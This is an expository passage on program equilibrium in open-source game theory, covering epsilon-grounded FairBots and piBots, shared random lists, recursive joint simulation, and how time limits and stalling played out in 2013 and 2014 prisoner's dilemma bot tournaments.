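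If ε is 1/3 or less, every p above zero lowers the opponent's payoff, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. The same limit applies to the stopping probability of randomly ranked MimicBots, because they also face a possible gain of 2 points and a possible loss of 3.

### Other payoffs, and the figure of 1/2

With general payoffs T, R, P and S, an opponent that defects with probability p gains

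p·[(T − R) − q(R − S) + pq(R + P − S − T)]

compared with always cooperating. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expression in square brackets changes in a straight line. If it is not positive at either end, it is not positive anywhere in between. Checking the two ends gives the condition for cooperation to be a best reply:

q ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) and q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The first inequality rules out gains from occasional defection, and the second rules out gains from constant defection. The table gives the highest ε that each allows.

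| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Limit from occasional defection | Limit from constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second row has the payoffs from Oesterheld's 2022 note, which accordingly states that two FairBots are an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. In 2013, solipsist wrote that cooperation was the best reply as long as ε was below 1/2. That is correct for the third row's payoffs. It would be wrong for the first row's, though the mistake would be easy to make, because considering only opponents that always defect gives 1/2.

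The two limits are equal whenever R + P = T + S. In such games, defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other does, and the other's defection always lowers that player's payoff by the same amount. The payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are an example, which Oesterheld described in the interview with Filan as each player either taking 1 point or giving the other player 3.

### Tit for tat in a single game

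The same two inequalities appear in the theory of repeated games. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability q that they play another. One of them plays tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. The other player could deviate in two basic ways:

- Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gains T − R now and costs R − S in the next round, if there is one. This does not pay if q(R − S) ≥ T − R, which is the first inequality.
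- Defecting in every round earns T in the first round and P in all later ones. The first round has a weight of 1 − q in the average and the later rounds have a weight of q, so this does not pay if (1 − q)T + qP ≤ R. Rearranging gives the second inequality.

If neither deviation pays, no more complicated one does, because tit for tat responds only to the last move.

The match arises because the chain of simulations, read from the bottom up, is a repeated game. The program at the bottom has no earlier move to copy, so it cooperates, as tit for tat does in the first round. Each program above it copies the move made one level below. The move at the top, the only one that earns points, corresponds to the last round. Oesterheld argues for this similarity in *Robust program equilibrium*, and in the interview he called the program "instantaneous tit-for-tat".

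The payoffs also match. If a player defects with probability p in every round against tit for tat, their average payoff is 3 + 2p in the first round and 3 − p − p² in each later round. Weighting these by 1 − q and q gives the formula derived above for an opponent of the FairBot.

Like tit for tat, the FairBot responds to a small amount of defection with a small amount of retaliation. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld did not think it was obvious how to punish an opponent that cooperates only 95 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.01, the FairBot defects against such an opponent 4.95 per cent of the time, whereas CliqueBot would defect every time. The opponent earns about 2.95 points against the FairBot.

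### Turning other strategies into programs

Tit for tat is one of many strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld's paper turns any such strategy, written π, into a program for the one-shot game:

```
πBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, make π's opening move
    otherwise, run the opponent against πBot
    and make π's reply to the observed move
```

If π is tit for tat, this is the FairBot. The construction also works for other two-player games, including those with more than two possible moves. Suppose each player contributes between 0 and 10 units to a joint project. One possible π opens with 0 and then contributes one unit more than the opponent did, up to the maximum. Two copies reach full contributions if their chain makes at least ten calls, which happens about 90 per cent of the time when ε is 0.01.

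Oesterheld mentioned strategies of this kind to Filan, who had suggested two other ways to respond to an opponent that departs from a good outcome. A program could punish the opponent or choose a move that guarantees itself an acceptable payoff. Oesterheld thought punishment was probably enough to determine which equilibria are possible, but that a robust program might also try being slightly more cooperative than its opponent. Researchers have studied repeated-game strategies mostly in the prisoner's dilemma, and he was unsure how much they knew about other games.

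Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded FairBot inherits properties of tit for tat, including its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. If the opponent always defects, it gets 5 and tit for tat gets 0 in the first round, and both get 1 in every later round. The first round has a weight of ε in the average, so the opponent's average advantage is 5ε.

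The same figure holds for the FairBot. The opponent leads by 5 points when it alone defects and trails by 5 when the FairBot alone defects, so its average lead is

5·[p(1 − qp) − (1 − p)qp] = 5εp.

Therefore, no opponent can outscore the FairBot by more than 5ε on average. The FairBot is still exploitable in the strict sense that Barasz and colleagues use, since an opponent sometimes defects while the FairBot cooperates. But with ε at 0.01, the average advantage is at most 0.05 points, and an opponent that always defects to get it scores an average of 1.04 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

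### What a single observed move leaves out

A πBot observes only one move by its opponent, so it cannot use many familiar strategies. Filan's example was win-stay, lose-switch, in which a player repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. To play this, a πBot would need to know its own move one level down, but the simulated opponent returns only the opponent's move. If the πBot also simulated itself, it would add a second call at every level, and for small ε the number of simulations would grow instead of dying out. A πBot also cannot wait for two defections in a row before it retaliates, or defect permanently after the first one.

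Cooper and colleagues show that the restriction also rules out some useful equilibria. In their example, the first player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to the second player, which doubles the money to 6. The second player can then be greedy, keeping 4 and returning 2, or charitable, keeping 2 and returning 4.

If the second player is greedy about half the time, both players average about 3 dollars. That is about what the first player would get by keeping the money, and much more than the 0 the second player would otherwise get. For the first player to always send the money in such an equilibrium, its πBot must send in response to both greed and charity. Since it can only observe one of those two moves, it sends the money whatever happens. The second player then does better by being greedy every time, so this is not an equilibrium.

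A program that observed several earlier moves could check whether greed and charity occurred in the agreed proportion. Cooper and colleagues designed a later version of the πBot that observes a longer history, and show that it can sustain this kind of equilibrium.

### The cost of repeated calls

A smaller ε makes the FairBot safer but slower. The table shows the average number of further calls when it plays a copy of itself and the average payoffs when it plays DefectBot.

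| ε | Further calls against a copy | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.999 | 1.004 |

Reducing DefectBot's advantage by a factor of ten takes roughly ten times as many calls. A player who expects few DefectBots can choose a fairly large ε, within the limit of 1/3.

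The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times among the program's difficulties. Filan objected to Oesterheld that two FairBots with a very small ε call each other again and again, although each additional call only passes the same move up the chain. A program that instead proves its opponent will cooperate needs to find the proof only once.

Oesterheld agreed that the calls were largely wasted and suggested a way to avoid them. Before running anything, a program could analyse both players' code and detect that no move is settled until a random stop occurs. It could then draw the number of further calls, N, directly, with probability ε(1 − ε)ᴺ. It would take the opening move of the last program in the chain and apply the N replies above it in order.

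The replies are often simple enough to combine. In the joint project example, a chain with N further calls produces a contribution of N or 10, whichever is smaller, so the program can draw N at random and compare it with 10 instead of running the chain. Between two FairBots, the opening move is cooperation and every reply leaves it unchanged, so the chain's length makes no difference and the program can cooperate without drawing a number.

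Filan observed that this analysis amounts to searching for certain proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but compared it to the way an ordinary compiler speeds up a program, by recognising particular patterns that it can safely simplify, without having to prove arbitrary facts about code. Filan also considered a cruder shortcut, in which the FairBot first checks whether the opponent's text matches its own. One extra space would make this check fail, as it does for CliqueBot, but the FairBot would lose only time, because it could still run the simulation.

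The FairBot can skip the calls only if it can read and analyse its opponent. It has to make them if the opponent is a large neural network, or if the rules allow programs only to run each other.

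## Simulating several opponents

In a three-player game, an ε-grounded FairBot has two opponents to simulate. If each call simulates both with probability 1 − ε and otherwise stops, it makes 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. This is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the average number of calls grows at each level despite the random stops. With ε at 0.01, it nearly doubles at each level and reaches about 926 at the tenth.

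Let h be the probability that a call ever returns a move. The call returns one immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both of its simulations have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the second is correct, because Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of finishing within a given number of levels starts at ε and never rises above ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.01, only one call in 99 returns a move. Programs of this kind can run forever whenever they make more than one call on average, so running slightly fewer simulations would not solve the problem. Raising ε to 1/2 would end the chains, but the programs would then ignore their opponents half the time.

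### When one simulation is not enough

A program can also simulate just one of its opponents. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which this works. Each cooperator gives 1 point to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points. Every program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its move. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), and that player loses more than it gains if ε is below 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting in return lowers every other player's score.

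In another of their games, the programs do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the points as they are or move 3 points between players 2 and 3, in either direction. The table shows what happens if player 2 defects.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
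| Everyone cooperates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects, nobody responds | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Only player 1 responds, by fining player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Only player 3 responds, by defecting | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both respond | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2 ends up with less than 6 only if both of the others respond to its defection. But player 3 responds by defecting, which looks the same as unprovoked defection. Suppose ε is close to zero, player 2 always defects, and player 1 simulates one of the others at random and fines it for defecting. Half the time, player 1 simulates player 2 and fines it. The other half, player 1 simulates player 3, sees it retaliate, and takes 3 points from it to give to player 2. For player 2, the two fines cancel out on average, so it earns 8.

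If player 1 always simulates player 2 instead, player 3 can gain by defecting. Player 2 defects in return, and player 1 fines player 2 and gives the money to player 3, who earns 11. To deter player 2 in this way, player 1's probability of simulating player 2 would have to exceed its probability of simulating player 3 by more than two-thirds. Deterring player 3 would require the reverse, so player 1 cannot deter both. Fining whichever player it did not simulate fails for similar reasons.

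### Drawing a time step

To solve both problems, Cooper and colleagues give each program an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, instead of having it draw a number whenever it needs one. A program that runs another program also chooses that program's list, so it can control when the other program stops.

```
πBot(opponents, list):
    let T be how many numbers come before the first one below ε
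    for each step t from 1 to T:
        run every player's program, including πBot,
        on the list with its first T + 1 − t numbers removed,
        and record the moves
    make π's reply to all the recorded moves
```

If the first number is below ε, T is 0 and the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it is at time step T + 1 of an imaginary repeated game, and it works out what everyone did at each earlier step.

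Suppose the three players above submit programs of this kind with ε at 0.1. Players 2 and 3 use a rule that cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Player 1's rule fines whoever defected first. Player 2, however, has altered its program to defect at step 1. All three programs receive a list that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so T is 2, and player 1's program does the following:

1. To find the moves at step 1, it runs all three programs on the list starting from 0.04. This number is below ε, so each makes its opening move. Player 2 defects and the others cooperate.
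2. To find the moves at step 2, it runs all three programs on the list starting from 0.35. For these programs T is 1, so each first runs all three on the list starting from 0.04 and gets the same opening moves. Player 1 then fines player 2, and player 3 defects.
3. In the real game, which is step 3, it has a record of both earlier steps. Player 2 defected at step 1 and player 3 only at step 2, so it fines player 2.

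The programs finish because every simulation reads from the same list of random numbers. In the naive version, each branch drew its own, and some branch was usually still running. Here all the branches stop at 0.04. Players can choose different values of ε, and the simulations still end no later than the first number below all of those values.

Player 1's program still makes many calls: 15 in the example, counting calls within calls, and 4ᵀ − 1 in general. If T is 10, that is more than a million, but only 30 of them are different, three for each step. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs repeat all this work, their average running time is infinite for small ε, even though they finish with probability 1. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that π is quick to compute.

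### Why the simulated programs behave as they would in the real game

A program that receives a list starting with 0.35 can tell that one step comes before its own, but not whether another program has removed a 0.62 from the front. The remaining numbers carry no information about the missing ones. The program therefore makes the same move in a simulation as in the real game, as does a program facing a MimicBot.

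This makes defection risky at every step. The step at which a player first defects is always (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to be in the past as to be the real game. If ε is 0.1, the other players are nine times as likely to have already seen the defection as to be surprised by it.

A player could try to avoid detection by using private random numbers. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who picks one of 20 resources at random to steal, when the others can prevent the theft only by guarding that resource. The other programs can reproduce the thief's choice if it uses the shared list of random numbers, but not if it uses a private list, because the choice in their simulations is then unrelated to the real one.

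Cooper and colleagues therefore have the programs run each other with a special command. If the simulated program reads its private list, the command returns a marker instead of a move, and π can treat the marker as a defection. The command checks only whether the program reads the list, because no general method can determine whether the program's move depends on the list. Players may also need private random numbers to punish a target unpredictably, so the programs have to distinguish a player who randomised first from one who randomised in response.

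Filan thought that programmers might not expect punishment for using their own random numbers. Oesterheld agreed that punishment was unnecessary when private randomness does no harm, and gave the example of choosing a password. Under this scheme, a player would have to choose it with the shared random numbers, so everyone else could work it out, and only the threat of punishment would stop them from using the password.

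### What programs can achieve with a shared list

Cooper and colleagues call these programs correlated ε-grounded πBots and prove a folk theorem for them that holds for any number of players. If payoffs are feasible with correlation and give each player strictly more than the others can hold that player to, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. In this equilibrium, every player submits a correlated ε-grounded πBot with the same, sufficiently small ε.

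"Feasible with correlation" means that the players may coordinate their random choices. For example, two friends who want to meet but prefer different restaurants can use the shared list to pick each restaurant half the time and never miss each other. In this respect the new theorem is more general than Tennenholtz's, which covers only payoffs from independent random choices. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a similar result in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), but their programs can read the exact probabilities with which the others choose each move, while a πBot observes only single moves.

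Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any of them defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

With a shared list, the pirates can submit programs that cooperate until someone does something else and then hire lawyers. A pirate whose first defection comes in the real game gains 4 pieces. If it comes at an earlier step, both other pirates hire lawyers and the defector loses at least 1 piece. The first defection is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to come at an earlier step as in the real game, so defecting has no expected gain if ε is 1/5 or less.

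The players could take the shared list from a public source, but Filan pointed out that there are many such sources and many ways to read them. Oesterheld accepted that the need to coordinate was a drawback of the new design, although a small mismatch in ε does not stop the programs from finishing. The players could also create the list themselves by each putting a random list in their program. The programs then add the lists together, keeping only the part of each sum after the decimal point. As long as one player's numbers are truly random, the others cannot influence the result.

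Real programs can store only a short random seed from which to compute the list. The number of possible lists is then finite, so there is a highest possible time step. A program at that step could defect without risk, as could a MimicBot with the highest rank. Cooper and colleagues hope that finding this step would take too much computation to be worthwhile if the seeds are long.

### Separate lists

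If there is no shared list, each program can use its own and pass it on to everyone it simulates. These uncorrelated ε-grounded πBots also finish with probability 1, but each program now simulates a different past. Oesterheld described two players facing a third, Alice. In the first player's simulations, both players see Alice defect and punish her, while in the second's, everyone has always cooperated. So in the real game, the first player punishes Alice and the second cooperates with her.

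This does not matter in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's move. Average payoffs then depend on how often each player makes each move, but not on which moves coincide. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated πBots can sustain any payoffs that are feasible with independent choices and give each player strictly more than the others can hold that player to. In the game with fines, for example, a player 2 that defects with probability q gains 5q and loses 6q(1 − ε), so the programs sustain cooperation when ε is below 1/6.

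The pirates' payoffs are not separable, because lawyers work only in pairs. Suppose pirate 1 decides using the number just after the first one below ε, and defects with probability 3/4. The simulations remove numbers only from before this point, so every simulation that starts from the same list gives the same answer. Another pirate therefore gains nothing by looking at more steps, and detects the defection with probability at most 3/4. Pirate 1's real decision and the other two pirates' observations are all independent.

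- If the others respond with lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 three-quarters of the time and 10 the rest of the time, an average of 13. Overall, pirate 1 averages 10.75.
- If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, and 10 when all three happen to cooperate, for an average of about 10.66.

Both averages are above 10, and mixing the two responses does not bring pirate 1's average below 10. Uncorrelated πBots therefore cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates.

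The general condition has the same form. A player can deviate with any probability q, and each of the others can respond with probability q, independently of the real deviation and of each other. Uncorrelated πBots can sustain the outcome if some set of responses ensures that every deviation reduces the player's payoff by at least a fixed multiple of q, but not if every set of responses leaves some deviation profitable. These conditions cover all but borderline cases.

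### A limit on all programs that only simulate

Other simulation-based programs can sometimes do better. In a harsher version of the earlier game about sending 3 dollars, player 2 either keeps all 6 dollars or returns 4. If player 2 keeps everything with a small probability q, it gains about 4q dollars on average. An uncorrelated πBot can withhold the money only about as often as it detects this greed, which costs player 2 about 2q dollars, so player 2 still comes out ahead.

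But player 2 could submit a program that always returns 4, and player 1 could run this program twice, on separate random numbers, and send the money only if it is fair both times. A greedy player 2 would then earn (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), or 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is never more than the 2 dollars it would earn by being fair. Player 1 can run player 2's program any number of times because that program simulates nobody.

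Cooper and colleagues ask what any such program could achieve. They call a program simulationist if it uses other programs only by running them, and if every opponent it supplies in those runs is either one of the players' programs or another simulationist program. Without the second condition, a program could run its opponent against a third program that compares texts, and so obtain information about the opponent's text indirectly. They also exclude programs that can fail to finish because of another program's move, such as one that runs forever when it observes a defection.

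Even with this freedom, the pirates cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness. The proof uses the number of simulation levels each program runs, which depends on the program's random numbers. A program that runs d levels can detect only how the others behave when they run fewer than d levels.

1. Let t be the largest number for which pirate 1 runs at least t levels with a probability of 3/4 or more. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it runs at least t levels.
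2. The others cannot deter this by defecting, because pirate 1 would still average at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. They need two lawyers.
3. Even if pirate 3 always hires one, pirate 2 must detect the defection at least 3/4 of the time. Pirate 2 must therefore run at least t + 1 levels with a probability of 3/4 or more.
4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects whenever it runs at least t + 1 levels. By the same argument, pirate 1 must run at least t + 2 levels with a probability of 3/4 or more. But t was the largest number for which this was true, so this is impossible.

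Each pirate would usually have to look further back than the other. Programs that compare texts avoid this problem because they always detect when a program is different. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, the pirates can therefore get 10 each. Cooper and colleagues conclude that simulation without shared randomness cannot achieve every outcome possible under the theorem.

Nobody has worked out exactly what it can achieve. Counting levels gives a condition that every simulationist equilibrium must meet, but meeting it may not be enough. In two-player games, the condition does not rule out outcomes that give each player more than their punishment payoff and are efficient in a strong sense, in that even small deviations by both players cannot benefit one without hurting the other. Nobody knows whether programs exist that sustain all these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues sketch a candidate that takes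 many samples at early steps and one at later steps, but they have not proved that it works.

### Simulating the game jointly

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a single device that simulates the whole game between the players' programs and shows all of them the result before they choose. One such simulation does not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated programs have no device of their own, a program that has observed a simulation must be in the real game, so it defects.

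In the recursive version, the simulated programs also have the device, as do the programs in their simulations, and so on. Each time the device is used, it has a fixed probability, such as 1 per cent, of not running a simulation, so the chain eventually ends. A program that has observed several simulations may be in the real game or in a simulation that others will observe.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, for any underlying game and any number of players. As in the FairBot's chain, the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. If the device simulates with probability p, the real game comes after k simulations with probability pᵏ(1 − p). In an endlessly repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before, the round after the first k has the same weight. The same strategies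 therefore give the same average payoffs in both, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies here too. One equilibrium uses grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it sustains cooperation as long as the device simulates at least half the time.

The equivalence also holds from the point of view of a program inside the game. However many simulations the program has observed, it should assign probability pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels below the real game, the same probability that a player in a repeated game assigns to n more rounds. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities when someone may be in the same situation several times without remembering it. This problem does not arise when a program chooses its move, because only one level in each game has any given number of simulations below it.

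A fixed limit on the number of simulations makes cooperation unravel, as a known last round does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the device runs at most three simulations, each with probability 0.8. A program that has observed three must be in the real game, so it defects.

Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated πBots as very roughly a decentralised version of this device. The device itself needs an operator whom all the players trust. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who each want to donate to a charity only if the other does too. They send programs to Cecile, who runs the joint simulation and donates the amounts that the real programs choose. The programs receive only numbers, so they cannot distinguish the real run from a simulation. If the programs had to pay through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of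 the banks' systems.

Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this folk theorem permits unfair outcomes. For example, one player could use grim trigger to demand that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues think this is less of a problem in practice, because players would have to agree to use the device and would do so only if they expected to gain. Oesterheld told Filan that he had "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems, since many of the equilibria they allow are barely better for him than the worst punishment the others could impose.

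## Time limits as a safeguard and as a weapon

A random stop does not protect a program from an opponent that loops forever or takes an hour over each move. Program games handle such opponents with two kinds of timeout: a deadline that the rules set for each program, and a limit that a program sets on how long it will simulate its opponent. If a program has ten seconds to move and spends all ten waiting for a simulated opponent, it misses its own deadline, so careful players need to write their own limits when the game has a deadline.

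### What a late program earns

Mennen's 2013 tournament gave each program ten seconds per game. A late program got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got the payoff of someone facing a defector. The same rule covered programs that crashed or returned anything other than the two permitted symbols. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rule produces this table, with the row player's payoff first.

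| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Be late** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 or 2 points more than being late, whatever the opponent does. Threatening to be late is no stronger than threatening to defect, because both leave the opponent with the same payoff. A player also gains no points by making its opponent late, since a late opponent is worth no more to it than a defecting one. Mennen chose the payoffs for these reasons.

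The tournament, however, gave its prize to the highest scorer, so a program could benefit from lowering a rival's score. If both programs defect, they earn 1 point each. If one defects and makes the other exceed the time limit, it still earns 1, but its rival earns 0. A participant pointed this out before the tournament, and Mennen replied that the effect would be small in a large field. With 21 entries, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains a player 2 points on each of the 19 rivals outside that game, while making the opponent late gains 1 point on one rival. Stalling is therefore worth trying only against opponents that would have defected anyway.

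Other rules change the incentive to stall. A 2014 tournament, in which programs played each other for 100 rounds, treated a late move as defection, so stalling a defector no longer lowered its score. In the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, one reader suggested giving both players −1 if either program failed to finish. This would stop players from stalling to improve their rank, but it would also let them punish opponents more harshly than by defecting. A program could demand that its opponent cooperate while it defects, and run forever if the opponent's code showed any other plan. The opponent would accept 0 to avoid −1. The same threat fails under Mennen's rule, because the opponent can always get 1 by defecting.

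### Timers that defect on slow opponents

Several of the 2013 entries ran their simulations in a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. If the simulation took too long, the main thread stopped it and defected. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a minimal program of this kind:

```
BudgetBot(opponent):
    run the opponent against BudgetBot for at most one second
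    if the run finishes, copy the opponent's move
    otherwise, defect
```

BudgetBot earns 1 instead of 0 against a program that never answers. An opponent cannot exploit BudgetBot just by being slow, because it defects against slow programs. But this harms slow programs that would have cooperated.

Two copies of BudgetBot, for example, always defect against each other, even though each is written to copy cooperation. Each runs the other, which runs the first again, and only a timer can end the chain. The outermost timer started first, so it expires first, and the outermost program defects without having observed a move.

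The ε-grounded FairBot does end the chain, but perhaps not soon enough. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the computer can run 100 FairBots, with the BudgetBots between them, in one second. BudgetBot runs out of time if none of those 100 FairBots stops at random, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The FairBot separately simulates BudgetBot, which runs out of time about as often, and copies its defection. The game then ends as follows:

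- Both cooperate about 40 per cent of the time.
- Both defect about 13 per cent of the time.
- One defects while the other cooperates about 46 per cent of the time.

Each program averages about 2.5 points instead of 3, although neither was written to exploit opponents. A larger ε or a longer time limit would raise their scores.

The post gives the example of BudgetBot against NiceProbeInspector, which edits its opponent's code before analysing it. The edit replaces BudgetBot's simulation with the answer "cooperate", which takes no time, so NiceProbeInspector concludes that the timer cannot expire, and it cooperates. In the real game, BudgetBot has to simulate NiceProbeInspector's whole analysis, and it defects if that takes more than a second. According to the post, any program with limited resources can fail to reach a verdict on its opponent, whatever method it uses. Programs that search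 for proofs up to a fixed length have the same difficulty.

### Stalling on purpose

Quinn's 2013 entry, which cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against everyone else, waited nine seconds before defecting. A program that simulated it twice against anything but a CooperateBot would need 18 seconds and miss the deadline. Quinn reasoned that, without the delay, such a program would have discovered that the entry was hostile and defected. Since the entry could expect only 1 point from that match anyway, it might as well take a point away from its opponent.

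The delay did not get in the way of exploiting JusticeBots, because the entry cooperated at once in their test.

HonoreDB, another participant, had submitted a program that began by simulating each opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot. It had no protection against slow opponents and ran out of time against Quinn's program. Quinn noticed afterwards that HonoreDB's program had cooperated with an entry that defected against everybody. If it had finished in time, Quinn's program might have exploited it too, in which case the delay hurt Quinn more than HonoreDB.

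A program with a timer loses much less. It stops the simulation, defects in time and earns 1 point, as it would have if Quinn's entry had answered quickly. Several readers raised this objection to "Hawkbot", a proposed program that would wait 9.999 seconds and then defect. Its inventor had misread the payoffs and thought it would earn more than 1 point when its opponents ran out of time.

Another reader had considered looping forever whenever the opponent's text was short, reasoning that a short text probably belonged to a test program inside someone else's simulation. This would make a JusticeBot run out of time, since the CooperateBot it uses as a test is very short. But stalling a JusticeBot earns only 1 point, while exploiting it earns 5.

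Players can also refuse to simulate opponents that look slow. In a later contest with a different game, *The Darwin Game*, one entrant wanted to run dozens of simulations per turn and worried that a slow opponent would use up the time. The entrant therefore simulated only programs whose source code contained at most two opening parentheses. This is quick to check before running anything, but an opponent can avoid being simulated by adding extra parentheses.

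### Stopping when the time is up

So8res suggested a version of MimicBot that uses the clock instead of a counter. The program records its start time in every copy of itself. Once a set period has passed, the next copy cooperates without simulating anything, and the cooperation passes back up the chain of simulations. An exploiter has no rank to guess, and the number of levels adjusts to the speed of the opponent and the computer.

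The drawback is that a game against another simulating program can last the whole period, even if both programs are simple. If the period is five seconds and the opponent is BudgetBot, BudgetBot stops after one second and defects. The MimicBot's simulation predicts this defection and the MimicBot copies it, so both earn 1.

It is also easy to exploit. Its copies contain the game's starting time, but the submitted program cannot, because nobody knows in advance exactly when a game will begin. BloodyShrimp's entry looked for this kind of difference, but here the player cannot avoid it. An opponent can cooperate when it finds a starting time and defect when it doesn't. The MimicBot simulates the opponent against a copy, observes cooperation and cooperates, while the real opponent defects and earns 5.

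A program that can check how long the current game has been running can use the elapsed time to distinguish the real game from a simulation, even if the simulated copy has the same source code. It can defect if the game has only just begun and cooperate if some time has passed, because by then it is probably inside a simulation. The FairBot would see the program cooperate in the simulation and so cooperate in the real game.

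### Answering quickly, and rewarding slow opponents

Running fast can help a program get cooperation from opponents that simulate it. DavidMonRoBot, an entry in the 2014 tournament, spent only a few hundred milliseconds per round on simulation, partly so that opponents could simulate it without running out of time. Tit for tat with no simulation would be faster still. By simulating a fast program, opponents can work out that cooperating raises their scores, but also exactly when it stops doing so. For example, tit for tat cannot punish a defection in the last round, and an opponent that can simulate it quickly will soon detect this.

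DavidMonRoBot also used time to classify its opponents. It ran each one, with a time limit, against a program that never answered. An opponent that simulated this program would get stuck, while one that didn't simulate would reply at once. DavidMonRoBot looked for ways to exploit the opponents that replied and played tit for tat with the rest. The test measures only delay, so it could mistake a simple program that pauses for a simulator, or a simulator with a very short timer for a simple program.

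TwoFacedTit, from the same tournament, used a similar test but responded more generously. In each round it ran the opponent against MirrorBot, a program that follows the naive copying rule. If the opponent took more than 10 milliseconds, TwoFacedTit cooperated. Otherwise it played tit for tat but defected in the last round. Its author reasoned that an opponent that simulated its counterpart would get stuck in an endless chain of simulations with MirrorBot. Such an opponent was probably simulating TwoFacedTit too, so TwoFacedTit should cooperate.

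This made it more cooperative towards programs like DavidMonRoBot's intended opponents, which take time to compute their moves, but fast, honest programs lost a few points in the last round. It can also be exploited with one line of code. A program that waits 11 milliseconds and then defects would meet cooperation in every round and win a 100-round match by 500 points to 0. Delay alone does not show whether an opponent is working out its move or only stalling. BudgetBot makes the opposite assumption about slow opponents and often loses the benefits of cooperation.

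### Why a program cannot trust the clock

A program that simulates its opponent can also control the opponent's clock. It can carry out the opponent's instructions itself, or rewrite them before running them, so that every request for the time returns a false answer. One participant in the 2013 discussion described a clock that runs 100 times too fast. An opponent with a ten-second limit would reach it after a tenth of a second and answer early. The simulator could then run it 100 times to measure how often it cooperated.

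The simulator could also delete any pauses. Quinn had heard that entrants might do this, so the entry checked the time after its nine-second wait. Quinn hoped the check would mislead anyone who had removed the wait, but nobody had.

Nested time limits cause trouble even when nobody is cheating. Before the 2014 tournament, a participant tested a program named TrollBot, unrelated to the proof-based TrollBot described earlier. It simulated its opponent playing against MirrorBot for up to 10 milliseconds, then played the opposite of the opponent's simulated move, or cooperated if time ran out. SmarterMirrorBot, one of the sample programs, ran the same test with the same limit and also cooperated if time ran out, but otherwise copied the simulated move.

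MirrorBot never finishes against itself, so both tests should have run out of time and both programs should have cooperated, for 300 points each over 100 rounds. Instead, TrollBot won 500 to 0. Another participant worked out why:

1. TrollBot started a 10-millisecond timer and ran SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot.
2. The simulated SmarterMirrorBot started its own 10-millisecond timer and ran MirrorBot against MirrorBot.
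3. TrollBot's timer expired first and sent a signal to stop the simulation.
4. The code for SmarterMirrorBot's timer intercepted the signal and treated it as its own.
5. SmarterMirrorBot concluded that its test had run out of time, and cooperated.
6. TrollBot received this move as if the simulation had finished normally, and defected.

The fault was in the tournament's timing code, which caught every kind of error signal without checking where it came from. The participant suggested a fix but warned that the result could still depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events happened first. An outer time limit has to override the limits inside it, and the inner limits have to be shorter so that the simulated programs have time to respond.

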